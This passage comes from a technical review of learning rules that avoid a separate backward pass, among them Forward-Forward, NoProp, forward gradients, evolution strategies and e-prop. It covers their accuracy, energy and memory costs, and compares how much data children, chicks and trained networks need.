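The researchers stimulated the fibres leading to a CA1 cell and injected current into the cell. Each trial had two halves of 100 milliseconds, representing prediction and outcome. In each half, the fibres received 25 or 50 pulses per second, and the cell received a correspondingly low or high current. They repeated the pattern ten times, with 400 milliseconds of rest between repetitions, and measured the strength of the connection about half an hour later.

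In the table, low activity is 1 and high activity is 2. A simple Hebbian rule adds the products of the two cells' activity, so it predicts the most strengthening for constant high activity. The temporal-derivative rule subtracts the first product from the second.

| Pulses per second | Hebbian total | Outcome minus prediction | Final strength (start = 1) | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 25 | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
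| 25, then 50 | 5 | +3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50, then 25 | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 50, then 50 | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

Rising activity strengthened the connections and falling activity weakened them. Neither constant rate produced a significant change. The rising and falling patterns had the same planned amount of stimulation, but their average effects were opposite and differed by 0.69, almost four times the standard error of that difference. No rule that depends only on total activity can explain this.

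The evidence that constant activity has no effect is weaker. The rising pattern had a larger effect than constant high activity by 0.33, with a standard error of about 0.17, so chance could plausibly account for the difference. With only 12 cells, the result for constant low activity is compatible with anything from moderate weakening to strengthening as large as the rising pattern produced.

Other mechanisms could make the order matter. Fibres that start at 50 pulses per second may use up some of their transmitter early and release less in the second half, so the same number of pulses could let in different amounts of calcium depending on their order. The synapse might also respond mainly to the end of each trial. In that case, constant high activity should have strengthened it about as much as the rising pattern did. The averages didn't show this, but they are uncertain enough to leave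 some room for this explanation. Jang and colleagues changed the activity of both cells together, so the experiment can't separate each cell's contribution. The receiving cells also often fired less than planned.

None of the patterns was truly constant, either, because every trial began with a jump from rest and ended with a fall back to it. The synapse apparently responded only to the change in the middle, either because the jump and the fall had no effect or because they cancelled out. An animal's neurons also change their activity whenever it moves its eyes, and a synapse that treated every such change as an error would often learn the wrong thing. O'Reilly's answer is that the rhythm of the thalamus separates predictions from outcomes, but the experiment couldn't test this because a slice of hippocampus has no thalamus attached.

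The slices came from the hippocampus of mice only 16 to 18 days old, while the theory is mainly about the neocortex. Bittner and colleagues found plateau-driven learning in the same kind of synapse. Jang and colleagues suggest that the cells learn in two ways, quickly through plateaus and slowly through changes in activity.

### How large the trained networks are

Most of these methods have trained only small networks. In some of their CIFAR-10 tests, Liao and colleagues used a forward path 200 units wide. Each image is 3,072 numbers, so the first layer has 614,400 weights, and each later hidden layer adds 40,000. Kimi-K3.1-Pro has millions of times as many weights. The 128-layer predictive coding networks are much deeper, but they too learned only simple tasks.

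These tests are small partly because ordinary computers are slow at simulating spikes or letting a network settle for every example, whereas a brain would do both physically. But feedback alignment also looked promising until Bartunov and colleagues tried it on harder problems, so success on small pictures is weak evidence that a method would work in a whole cortex.

Still images also leave out the problem of time, since a synapse in the brain has to match errors with earlier activity. The Bern group has addressed this separately. Bernstein Network's *From brains to AI* (2026) describes the group's theory of how cortical neurons could use local signals as they arrive to learn patterns such as speech and music.

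## Training methods without a separate backward pass

The brain circuits in the last section still send error information back from the output. Other methods omit this step or combine it with the forward calculation. They may train each layer on its own objective, estimate the gradient from random changes to the weights, carry a running record forward in time, or send inputs and errors through the network together. Their inventors often hope to save memory, because a network doesn't have to store activations for a backward pass it never runs. However, checkpointing also saves memory and still gives the exact gradient, so a new method has to improve on checkpointing too.

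### Forward-Forward

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass, so that one pass uses "positive" data and the other uses "negative" data. To train a digit reader, the computer writes a label into the first ten pixels of each image (Beigzad, *NetworkFF*, 2025). The correct label makes a positive example, and a wrong label makes a negative one.

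Each layer has a goodness score $G$, usually the sum of its squared activations. Training raises the score for positive examples and lowers it for negative ones, using a separate loss for each layer:

$$L_l = -\log\sigma(G_l^+ - \theta) - \log\sigma(\theta - G_l^-)$$

Here $\theta$ is a threshold, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The hidden unit of the two-weight network has an activation of 2, so its goodness is 4. With a threshold of 2, the probability that the example is positive is σ(2), or 0.88. If the example is positive, the gradient for $w_1$ is −0.12 × 2 × 2 × 1 = −0.48, and a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to about 2.05. If it is negative, the gradient is 0.88 × 4 = 3.52, and the weight falls to about 1.65.

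Baldi and Sadowski argued that information about the target has to reach the early weights somehow. In Forward-Forward, it arrives with the input, because the label is part of the image.

The computer still has to keep a layer's input and activations until it has updated that layer, but it can then discard them. It also rescales the activations before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could get a high goodness score by copying large activations from the layer before. The simplest way to classify a new image is to run it through the network once with each possible label and choose the label with the highest total goodness. For digits, that takes ten forward passes instead of one.

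#### Accuracy

Beigzad's version of the original algorithm classified 92.0% of test images correctly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Letting each layer's score include the scores of other layers raised this to 93.8%. Beigzad and Verma (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward–Forward Learning*, reached 94.45% with harder negative examples and a more detailed goodness score, although their network also had an extra layer. These are poor results for MNIST, on which Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, got 98.2% from a small network trained by backpropagation. They also found that carefully tuned Forward-Forward came within about one percentage point of backpropagation on the kind of network it was designed for.

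The gap is much larger on harder images. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, trained networks with 18 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 95 to 96% accuracy, while methods based on goodness reached 31 to 42%. Methods that trained each layer to predict the class directly scored 5 to 8 points below backpropagation.

Some newer versions of Forward-Forward have narrowed the gap with backpropagation. *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) reports 89.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.87% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Backpropagation reaches 61.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) reports 50.38% on the same set and 71.60% on a 100-category version of ImageNet. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026)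 compares published variants, including one that reached 25.70% on the full thousand-category ImageNet when trained from scratch. Backpropagation gets about 70% from the same type of network.

#### Why depth makes it worse

Wu and colleagues give two explanations. One is that all the layers change at the same time, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. They prove that the average loss falls quickly to within some distance of its minimum, but not that it has to stop there. In their small experiments, the loss did level off, at a value that depended on the number of layers.

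Second, different inputs can produce increasingly similar activations in deeper layers. Goodness then pushes all of these activations in nearly the same direction, which doesn't separate them. Under backpropagation, two images whose activations have become similar but that need different answers still get different error signals. The proof of this part assumes independent random weights, which trained weights are not, so the experiments are better evidence.

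In the most useful experiment, Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let error signals travel within each block but not between blocks.

| Layers in each block | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.0% |
| 3 | 67.6% |
| 6 | 76.2% |
| 12 | 78.7% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% |

With all 12 layers in one block, the network had a full backward pass but still used a goodness objective. So about 26 of the 33 points between the first and last rows seem to come from blocking the error signals, and about 7 from the objective.

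### NoProp

NoProp, which Qinyu Li, Yee Whye Teh and Razvan Pascanu introduced in 2025, trains each block of a network separately, without needing the output of earlier blocks. It uses an idea from image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures, but in NoProp the noise is in the label. Each block receives the image and a noisy version of the correct label, and learns to predict the clean label.

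Suppose the label is the number 3. An early block might receive −0.4, which is nearly all noise, and a late block might receive 2.8. In ordinary training, the late block's input has to come from the earlier blocks. Here the computer can make that input directly by adding a little noise to the 3, so it can train the blocks in any order, or at the same time on different machines. To classify a new image, it starts with pure noise and runs the blocks in sequence, each removing more of the noise from the label.

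NoProp needs to store activations for only one block at a time, but it uses backpropagation inside each block. It reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, roughly the same as backpropagation on a comparable network. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained by backpropagation reached 95% or more, so NoProp has matched backpropagation only in a setting where backpropagation doesn't do especially well.

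### Estimating the gradient from random directions

Exact forward mode needs a pass for every weight, and *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) rules it out for neural networks for this reason. A forward gradient is a cheaper alternative. The computer picks a random direction $v$, which is a list with one number for each weight, and uses forward mode to find how fast the loss changes when all the weights move in that direction together. It then multiplies the direction by that rate:

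$$\hat g = (g \cdot v)\,v$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $g \cdot v$ is the rate. One forward pass gives the rate without computing $g$.

The true gradient of the two-weight network is (−1, −4). In the direction (1, 1), the loss changes at a rate of −1 − 4 = −5, so the estimate is (−5, −5). In the direction (1, −1), the rate is −1 + 4 = 3, so the estimate is (3, −3). The two estimates average to (−1, −4), the true gradient. If every entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, these are the only possible estimates, because reversing a direction gives the same estimate.

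The second estimate has the wrong sign for $w_1$, but a step of size 0.1 still lowers the loss from 2 to about 1.34 because the change to $w_2$ more than offsets the error. With small enough steps, a forward gradient never raises the loss, though some of the movement may be in directions that don't lower it.

#### Why more weights mean more noise

For any single weight, the estimate is

$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j\neq i} v_i v_j\, g_j$$

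The first term is the correct answer. The sum is noise from all the other weights. Each term in the sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so the noise averages out to zero over many directions, but its typical size grows with the number of terms. For $n$ weights, the average squared length of the error in the whole estimate is

$$(n-1)\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

In the two-weight network, the squared length of the gradient is 1 + 16 = 17. The errors in the two estimates are (−4, −1) and (4, 1), and each has a squared length of 17, as the formula predicts.

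The digit reader has 13,002 weights, so the noise in a single estimate is about 114 times as long as the gradient. Averaging over $K$ directions divides the noise by $\sqrt{K}$, so it takes about 13,000 directions to make the noise as small as the gradient. That requires about as many forward passes as nudging every weight in turn.

Forward gradients are most attractive when a calculation has few parameters but many steps. In tests for *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023), their peak memory stayed the same regardless of the calculation's length. Memory grew in proportion to length for ordinary backpropagation and with the square root of length for checkpointing. But forward gradients needed more training steps, and each step took longer.

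#### Fine-tuning without derivatives

A zeroth-order method estimates the rate from the loss alone. The computer moves the weights a small distance along $v$, then the same distance in the opposite direction from the starting point, and compares the two losses. With a distance of 0.01 in the direction (1, 1), the two-weight network gives −4.99975 instead of −5. The computer doesn't have to store $v$, because it can save the random seed and generate the same numbers again when it updates the weights. Training then takes little more memory than running the model.

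In 2023 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues used this approach, which they called MeZO, to fine-tune language models with up to 66 billion weights. It reduced memory use by up to a factor of 12 and was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning with backpropagation on many tasks.

By the formula above, 66 billion weights should make the estimates too noisy to use. Malladi and colleagues' explanation for why training still works is that a pretrained model is already close to a good solution, and its loss curves strongly in only a few directions. The number of steps then depends on those few directions, and noise in the others does little harm. A network with random starting weights doesn't have this advantage.

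#### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies test many random changes at once and move the weights toward the ones that worked best. If $M$ is a table of weights, $E_i$ a table of random changes, $s$ their size and $F$ a score to maximise, such as the loss with its sign reversed, the update is

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i\,F(M + sE_i)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $N$ is the number of altered copies, called the population.

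The copies can run on separate machines that exchange only their scores. Within one GPU, however, giving every copy its own full table of changes is slow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) builds each table by multiplying a random column by a random row, so a 1,000-by-1,000 table needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The copies can also share the main multiplication by $M$ and add their own small corrections afterwards. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights, and brought it to 91% of the speed of running the model. Each table built this way can represent only a very restricted change, but adding thousands of them together removes that restriction.

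Sarkar and colleagues also pretrained a small recurrent language model, using populations of up to 1,048,576. The model has 6 layers of 256 units, and its weights and activations are 8-bit integers. Ordinary backpropagation is awkward here because rounding to integers has no useful gradient. On unseen text, the model's loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation.

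It is impressive that such a network can learn at all, but this is weak evidence that evolution strategies are better than backpropagation. The two networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which usually works badly for transformers. The evolved model also needed a huge population, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that methods with only two evaluations per update are unsuitable for pretraining.

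The case for evolution strategies is stronger in fine-tuning for reasoning, where the training signal is often just whether the final answer was right. Backpropagation can't differentiate through that judgement, so the standard methods, like evolution strategies, have to estimate a gradient from random attempts. One of these, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Sarkar and colleagues found their evolution strategy competitive with GRPO. On a number puzzle, with a model of about 1.5 billion weights, it could fit 1,024 simultaneous attempts on a single GPU, compared with 64 for GRPO.

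*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out another advantage. The score can depend on a model's answers in several separate contexts, for example on whether they are consistent. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) warns that continued training of this kind can damage abilities the model already had.

### Learning while a sequence is still running

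Real-time recurrent learning computes the same gradient as backpropagation through time, but while the sequence is still running. It applies forward-mode differentiation to a recurrent network. Alongside each activation, the computer stores how much that activation would change if each weight had been slightly different since the start of the sequence.

For a single unit with recurrent weight $w$ and a positive total input, the record $P_t$ follows

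$$P_t = h_{t-1} + w\,P_{t-1}$$

The first term is the weight's direct effect at the current step. The second is its effect on earlier activations, which the network has carried forward. In the earlier example, the weight is 2 and the activations are 1, 2, 4 and 8. The record starts at 0 and becomes 1, then 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, then 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. Multiplying 12 by the final error of −2 gives the same gradient as before, −24, without going back through the sequence.

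The record stays the same size however long the sequence is, but it grows very quickly with the size of the network. A fully connected recurrent network with 1,000 units has a million recurrent weights, and each weight can affect every unit, so the record has a billion entries. Updating it takes about a trillion multiplications per step, compared with a few million for backpropagation through time. For a sequence of 1,000 steps, backpropagation through time stores only a million activations per example.

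The method doesn't solve the brain's locality problem either. To follow it exactly, a synapse would need information about how its own strength had affected distant neurons.

#### E-prop

E-prop, short for "eligibility propagation", keeps a much smaller record by leaving out most of the routes through which a weight affects the network. For each weight, it tracks only the effect on the receiving unit and on that unit's own internal state, such as a slowly fading voltage. It ignores effects that pass through other units. For example, if a weight affects unit A, A affects unit B, and B later affects A, e-prop leaves out the effect that returns to A through B.

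This leaves one number per weight, or a million for the network above. That number serves as the eligibility trace in a three-factor rule, with a learning signal for each unit. Millidge (2025), in *Generalizing E-prop to Deep Networks*, notes that this reduces computation to the level of backpropagation through time. Most work on e-prop uses a single recurrent layer, and Millidge extends the method to several.

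E-prop only approximates the gradient, and the accuracy of the approximation depends on the task. It should work well when units store the necessary information in their own internal state. It should do worse when that information exists only as activity passing back and forth between units, because e-prop leaves those paths out of its gradient calculation.

#### Sending the errors forward

Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues have explored a stranger possibility, which is to compute the error signals themselves in forward order. In the example with a weight of 2, backpropagation through time started with an error signal of −2 and doubled it to −4 and then −8. If the computer somehow knew the −8 at the start, it could halve it at each step forward instead. It could then pair each error signal with the activation for that step as the network produced it:

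$$(-8 \times 1) + (-4 \times 2) + (-2 \times 4) = -24$$

This is the exact gradient again, and the computer hasn't had to store the activations or build the huge record of real-time recurrent learning.

One difficulty is finding the −8, because the first error signal depends on everything that happens afterwards. The network has to go through the whole sequence once before it can begin, so strictly speaking the method doesn't learn from a sequence while seeing it for the first time.

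Numerical instability is a more serious problem, and Zucchet reports that it arises when the network forgets. With a weight of 0.5, the influence of an early input halves at every step, so the error signals double at every step going forward. Any rounding error in the starting value doubles with them, and after 50 steps the result is useless. Useful recurrent networks generally have to forget some things, so the problem isn't rare. In a network with many units, the method has to divide by a table of slopes and weights instead of a single weight. If a ReLU unit is off, its slope is zero and the division is impossible.

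### Inputs and errors at the same time

Equilibrium propagation, described in the last section, needs two phases because it compares a network's free state with a nudged one. Dual propagation, a single-phase version that Rasmus Høier and colleagues published in 2023, keeps two states at the same time. Each unit has two compartments with slightly different activations. The average of the two activations represents the unit's activation, and the difference between them represents its error.

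The two-weight network can illustrate how such a comparison could work. One copy of the network settles with its output nudged toward the target at a strength of 0.1, and another settles with an equal nudge away from it. Their hidden activations are 2.76 and 2.54, respectively. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives a change of 1.13 for $w_1$. The exact gradient gives 1.11, and the earlier comparison with the free state gave 0.98. Nudging in both directions is more accurate because the largest errors cancel.

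Keeping both states in each unit at the same time removes the need to store one while waiting for the other, but every unit has to hold two values. With this method, Høier and colleagues came close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. A brain would also need to keep the two compartments matched, since any unrelated difference between them would look like an error.

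Latent equilibrium deals with another reason for separate phases, which is that neurons are slow. A neuron's voltage lags behind its input, and the lag adds up from layer to layer, so errors come back late. In 2021 Paul Haider and colleagues proposed that a neuron's output depends on where its voltage is heading as well as on where it is:

$$\text{output} = f\!\left(u + \tau\,\frac{du}{dt}\right)$$

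Here $u$ is the voltage and $\tau$ is the time constant of the lag. Suppose a neuron has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and a jump in its input starts moving the voltage from 1 to 2. After 5 milliseconds the voltage has reached only 1.39, but it is still rising by 0.061 per millisecond, and 1.39 + 10 × 0.061 = 2. The neuron can therefore respond as if its voltage were already 2.

When every neuron does this, activations and errors stay nearly in step and the weights can change continuously. The network doesn't have to store a history, but errors still travel back along return connections, so the problem of matching weights remains. Haider and colleagues got results similar to backpropagation on small image tasks. The University of Bern group's later theory of learning in time extends the idea by letting the lag and the correction differ, so a neuron can also keep a short memory of its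 input.

### Energy and memory on real hardware

Spyra and Dzwinel measured power and memory directly in almost 1,000 training runs on an A100 GPU, rather than arguing for efficiency from operation counts, as researchers often do. Forward-Forward used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy as backpropagation, and its memory use ranged from 9% lower to 6% higher. The Cascaded Forward algorithm, which trains a separate predictor for each block, used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much energy as backpropagation. Its main version was 17 to 19 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

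Mono-Forward did better. It gives each layer its own matrix of weights for predicting the class, and trains the layers one after another without sending error signals between them. The table shows results for networks with three hidden layers of 2,000 units each, with energy use measured relative to backpropagation.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Energy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
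| Backpropagation | 62.5% | 1 | 32.9% | 1 |
| Mono-Forward, about the same number of passes through the data | 61.4% | 0.80 | 32.9% | 0.88 |
| Mono-Forward, until it stops improving | 66.4% | 3.20 | 37.9% | 3.77 |

Mono-Forward can save some energy or gain some accuracy, but it didn't do both in the same run. Spyra had earlier reported energy savings of up to 41% and training up to 34% faster. The newer study shows how much such figures depend on when training stops.

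The gain in accuracy is surprising because blocking error signals between layers should make a network worse. To test whether the extra predictors caused the gain, Spyra and Dzwinel added them to ordinary backpropagation, and accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. Blocking the error signals was the largest single source of improvement. Spyra and Dzwinel suggest that training one layer at a time may limit overfitting, where a network learns quirks of its training examples. However, these networks were unusually weak for images because they treated each picture as a plain list of numbers. In the same study, a small convolutional network trained by backpropagation got 85.6% on CIFAR-10.

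The energy saving may also depend on the hardware. Mono-Forward took about as long as backpropagation on CIFAR-10 but drew less power, 63 watts instead of 77. The GPU was idle most of the time with both methods, so the difference would probably shrink on a smaller or busier GPU.

#### When saved memory is useful

Mono-Forward reduced peak memory by 27.5% on CIFAR-10, from 299 to 217 megabytes. The GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory, so the saving made no practical difference. Saving memory matters when a shortage limits training, for example when a model is too large to train or the batch has to be too small to keep the GPU busy.

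Training across several GPUs can create such a limit. Suppose each of eight GPUs holds one eighth of a network's layers. Under backpropagation, the first GPU must store its activations until the error signals come back from the other seven. Meanwhile, it processes further examples, whose activations it must also store. If each GPU could update its own layers immediately, it would need room for the activations of only one small batch at a time.

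Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SOLO* with a 96-layer language model. Their local method cut peak activation memory from 17.4 to 2.5 gigabytes. They used the freed memory for larger batches, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast as the best backpropagation setup they measured. Backpropagation with full recomputation needed even less memory, 2.1 gigabytes, but lost a quarter of its speed. When Yin and colleagues limited the link between two GPUs to one gigabit per second, the local method slowed down by 1.2% and backpropagation by 51%.

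Without such a bottleneck, saving memory can slow training. With a 340-million-weight model that fit on each GPU, the local method used about half as much memory but trained 16% more slowly.

### How far these methods have gone on language models

Forward-Forward has done badly at language modelling. Wu and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model just as uncertain. With 51 million weights, backpropagation reached a perplexity of 39 and Forward-Forward reached 256. With 124 million weights and more data, backpropagation improved to 28, while Forward-Forward stayed about the same at 258. Training each layer to predict the next word directly gave 42, still well behind backpropagation.

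SOLO has come closest to backpropagation in pretraining at a larger scale. It divides a model into two or four modules of several layers each. A small extra network, called a head, predicts the next word from each module's output, and no error signals pass between modules. In most local methods, each head learns its own readout, the final table of weights that turns activations into scores for each word, but SOLO's heads all use a copy of the full model's readout from the previous step. This gives the earlier modules some information about what the last module has learned, without making them wait for its errors.

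In a test on a model with 40 million weights, sharing the readout reduced the angle between the local gradients and those from backpropagation from about 59 degrees to about 46. Yin and colleagues then trained models with up to 2 billion weights on 15 billion tokens.

| Training (2 billion weights) | Perplexity | Average score on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 20.93 | 46.1% |
| SOLO, two modules | 21.57 | 45.8% |
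| SOLO, four modules | 22.21 | 45.3% |

The relative gap in perplexity was smaller than for the 340-million-weight models, which is encouraging. But SOLO only shortens the backward pass, since with two modules, each one still runs ordinary backpropagation through 12 layers. Adding modules also adds heads, and dividing the 340-million-weight model into eight modules would have increased the computation per token by 89%. Kimi-K3.1-Pro also has 1,400 times as many weights as the largest SOLO model, so it isn't clear that the gap would stay small at that size.

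Methods without a separate backward pass have gone further in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies can now adjust every weight in models with billions of weights, but those models acquired nearly all their capabilities through backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, find that across many kinds of network, the largest still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They attribute this partly to today's chips, which are built for large, regular multiplications and handle scattered local updates poorly. Hardware may well hold back networks of spiking neurons, but it is a less convincing explanation for the limited scale of Forward-Forward, which uses the same large multiplications as backpropagation.

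## How much experience brains and artificial networks need

The best-known evidence that brains need less data than artificial networks is that a child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on. But the child and the model start out different and end up with different abilities. The amount of data also depends on the unit, since a chick that spends a week with a single object has seen either one object or about three million images of it. A fair comparison has to specify what counts as a sample, what each learner brought to the task, and what level of performance they both reached.

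### Words heard and words read

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

The number of words children hear varies a lot. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, describe recording 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, typically for more than two and a half years. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, used software to transcribe the speech near eight of these infants and counted between 6 and 27 million words per child over 495 to 990 days. At the same daily rates, the child who heard the most speech would hear at least 50 million words by age five, and the child who heard the least at most 22 million.

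These counts leave out speech outside the home, but they include conversation not addressed to the child. A count of only the speech addressed to the child would be lower, and in some places far lower. By some estimates, adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia speak directly to young children for only about half a minute per hour.

The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, use Chinchilla for comparison. This language model from 2022 trained on 1.4 trillion words, well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. For a five-year-old who has heard 50 million, the ratio is 28,000. (Strictly speaking, the 1.4 trillion are tokens. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, which brings the ratio down to 21,000.)

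Newer models are often trained on more text for their size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who want a model that is cheap to run now train it on as many as 2,000 tokens per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights would train on 16 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is 240,000 times as many as the five-year-old has heard.

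None of these ratios measures sample efficiency, because the model and the child don't perform equally well. The model can write programs and answer questions about medicine in many languages, which a five-year-old can't do. We can compare them better by training a model on only as many words as a child hears and seeing how much it learns.

### Training on 100 million words

BabyLM has done this since 2023. Entrants in its two standard tracks train a model on less than 100 million or 10 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). One of the main tests is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The model should give the correct sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

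The table shows results that Bazin and colleagues collected. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 round, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words.

| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |
| 20 adults combined | – | 96% |

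By this measure, the best small model is only a few points behind a person. But the 2024 rules didn't limit how many times a model could train on the text. GPT-BERT's text also differed from what a child hears, since only about a tenth of it was speech to children and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model.

The 2025 round allowed at most ten passes. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, retrained GPT-BERT under this rule as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, the best GPT-BERT baseline averaged 63.0 across the language tests, and the winning new entry averaged 58.4. In the smaller track, the winner averaged 58.3, one point ahead of the best baseline.

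Entries for the 2026 round haven't beaten GPT-BERT's earlier BLiMP score either. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the new multilingual track covers three languages, and the best score posted in any of them by September was 80.75%, for English. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a model that learns to split words into pieces during training instead of following a fixed scheme. It scored 78.2%, compared with 74.7% for the GPT-2 baseline on the same text.

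A separate Chinese competition set a limit of 102 million words. Song, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* that the winning model also had to predict how words are pronounced. A child gets that information by hearing the words, but a model that reads Chinese characters mostly doesn't.

Small models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", not the first, to the front. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly beat chance on tests of question formation, and that more text within this range didn't help. Charpentier and colleagues highlight a study of conversational implications in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive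 about the first BabyLM round, concluding that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by mechanisms plausible for a person.

#### One child's own input

Raviv and colleagues made a closer match by training a model on the speech around each of their eight infants. The model started with random weights and no built-in information about English sounds or words. It processed the speech in its original order, one day at a time. It first learned to divide the sound into short units, then to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a sequence of units as learned when the model could reliably predict it. The model learned thousands of words, and its vocabulary grew at about the same pace as the child's.

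This is strong evidence that everyday speech contains enough information for a network to pick out words. However, the model learned only what words sound like, while the parents' reports it had to match were about words their children understood or said. The model also had cleaner input, because Raviv and colleagues replaced the noisy recordings with a computer voice reading the transcripts. They also used three adjustable settings, such as the learning rate, to account for differences between the children, which makes the close match in pace less impressive.

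### Limited text and unlimited computation

The supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Kim and colleagues therefore asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. They used 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is slightly more than a 13-year-old has heard.

Training a larger model and repeating the text more often helped at first, but then the models began to overfit, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, which makes it harder for a network to memorise its training text. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2.

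With this change, the loss on unseen text fell steadily as models grew:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in billions. A model with 300 million weights has a predicted loss of about 3.60, and one with 1.4 billion has about 3.47. No model of this kind could get below 3.43, however large it was.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million weights separately on the same text and averaged their outputs. Three of these models together achieved a loss below the 3.43 limit. The predicted loss for an unlimited number was 3.34, or 3.27 if each model made more passes over the text with less weight decay. They estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of increasing both the number and the size of the models. Running many models takes a lot of computation, but a single 300-million-weight model could learn from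 a group of eight and keep 83% of the improvement.

The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely large models from runs with at most 1.4 billion weights. In a more direct test on mathematical text, a group of models trained with repeated passes over 4 billion tokens did better than standard training on 73 billion. All these models learned by ordinary backpropagation, so data efficiency can improve severalfold without a new learning rule.

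BabyLM entrants can make a similar trade, because the rules limit words and passes but not computation, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. But Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and scores in the two standard tracks.

### Newborn chicks and vision transformers

Researchers can control everything a newborn chick sees, which they can't do with a child, because chicks walk on their first day and need no parental care. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that chicks learn to recognise an object after growing up with only that one, while machine learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images. The comparison counts objects for the chicks but images for the machines.

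Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, compared the two more fairly. They used an earlier experiment in which each chick hatched in darkness and spent its first week alone in a chamber with two display walls. It saw only one object, a virtual one that rotated through a 60-degree range. In the second week, one wall showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar object. The chick chose correctly if it spent more time with the familiar object. The chicks did well on all 11 new viewpoint ranges, even though changing the angle could alter the image more than changing the object.

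Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick saw as it moved around. They then trained vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches, on 80,000 of these pictures. Without labels, the networks learned to produce similar activations for pictures less than a third of a second apart and different activations for other pictures. This works because an object usually stays in view from one moment to the next.

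To test the networks, the researchers fixed the weights and trained one extra layer to tell the two objects apart. When this layer was trained on 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested on the last, all the networks matched or beat the chicks, although the smallest network did worse than the larger ones. The networks still did about as well as the chicks in a harder version, where the layer was trained on one range and tested on the other 11. A second type of vision transformer also matched the chicks. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021) had already used the same simulated chamber to train convolutional networks, which have some built-in assumptions about images.

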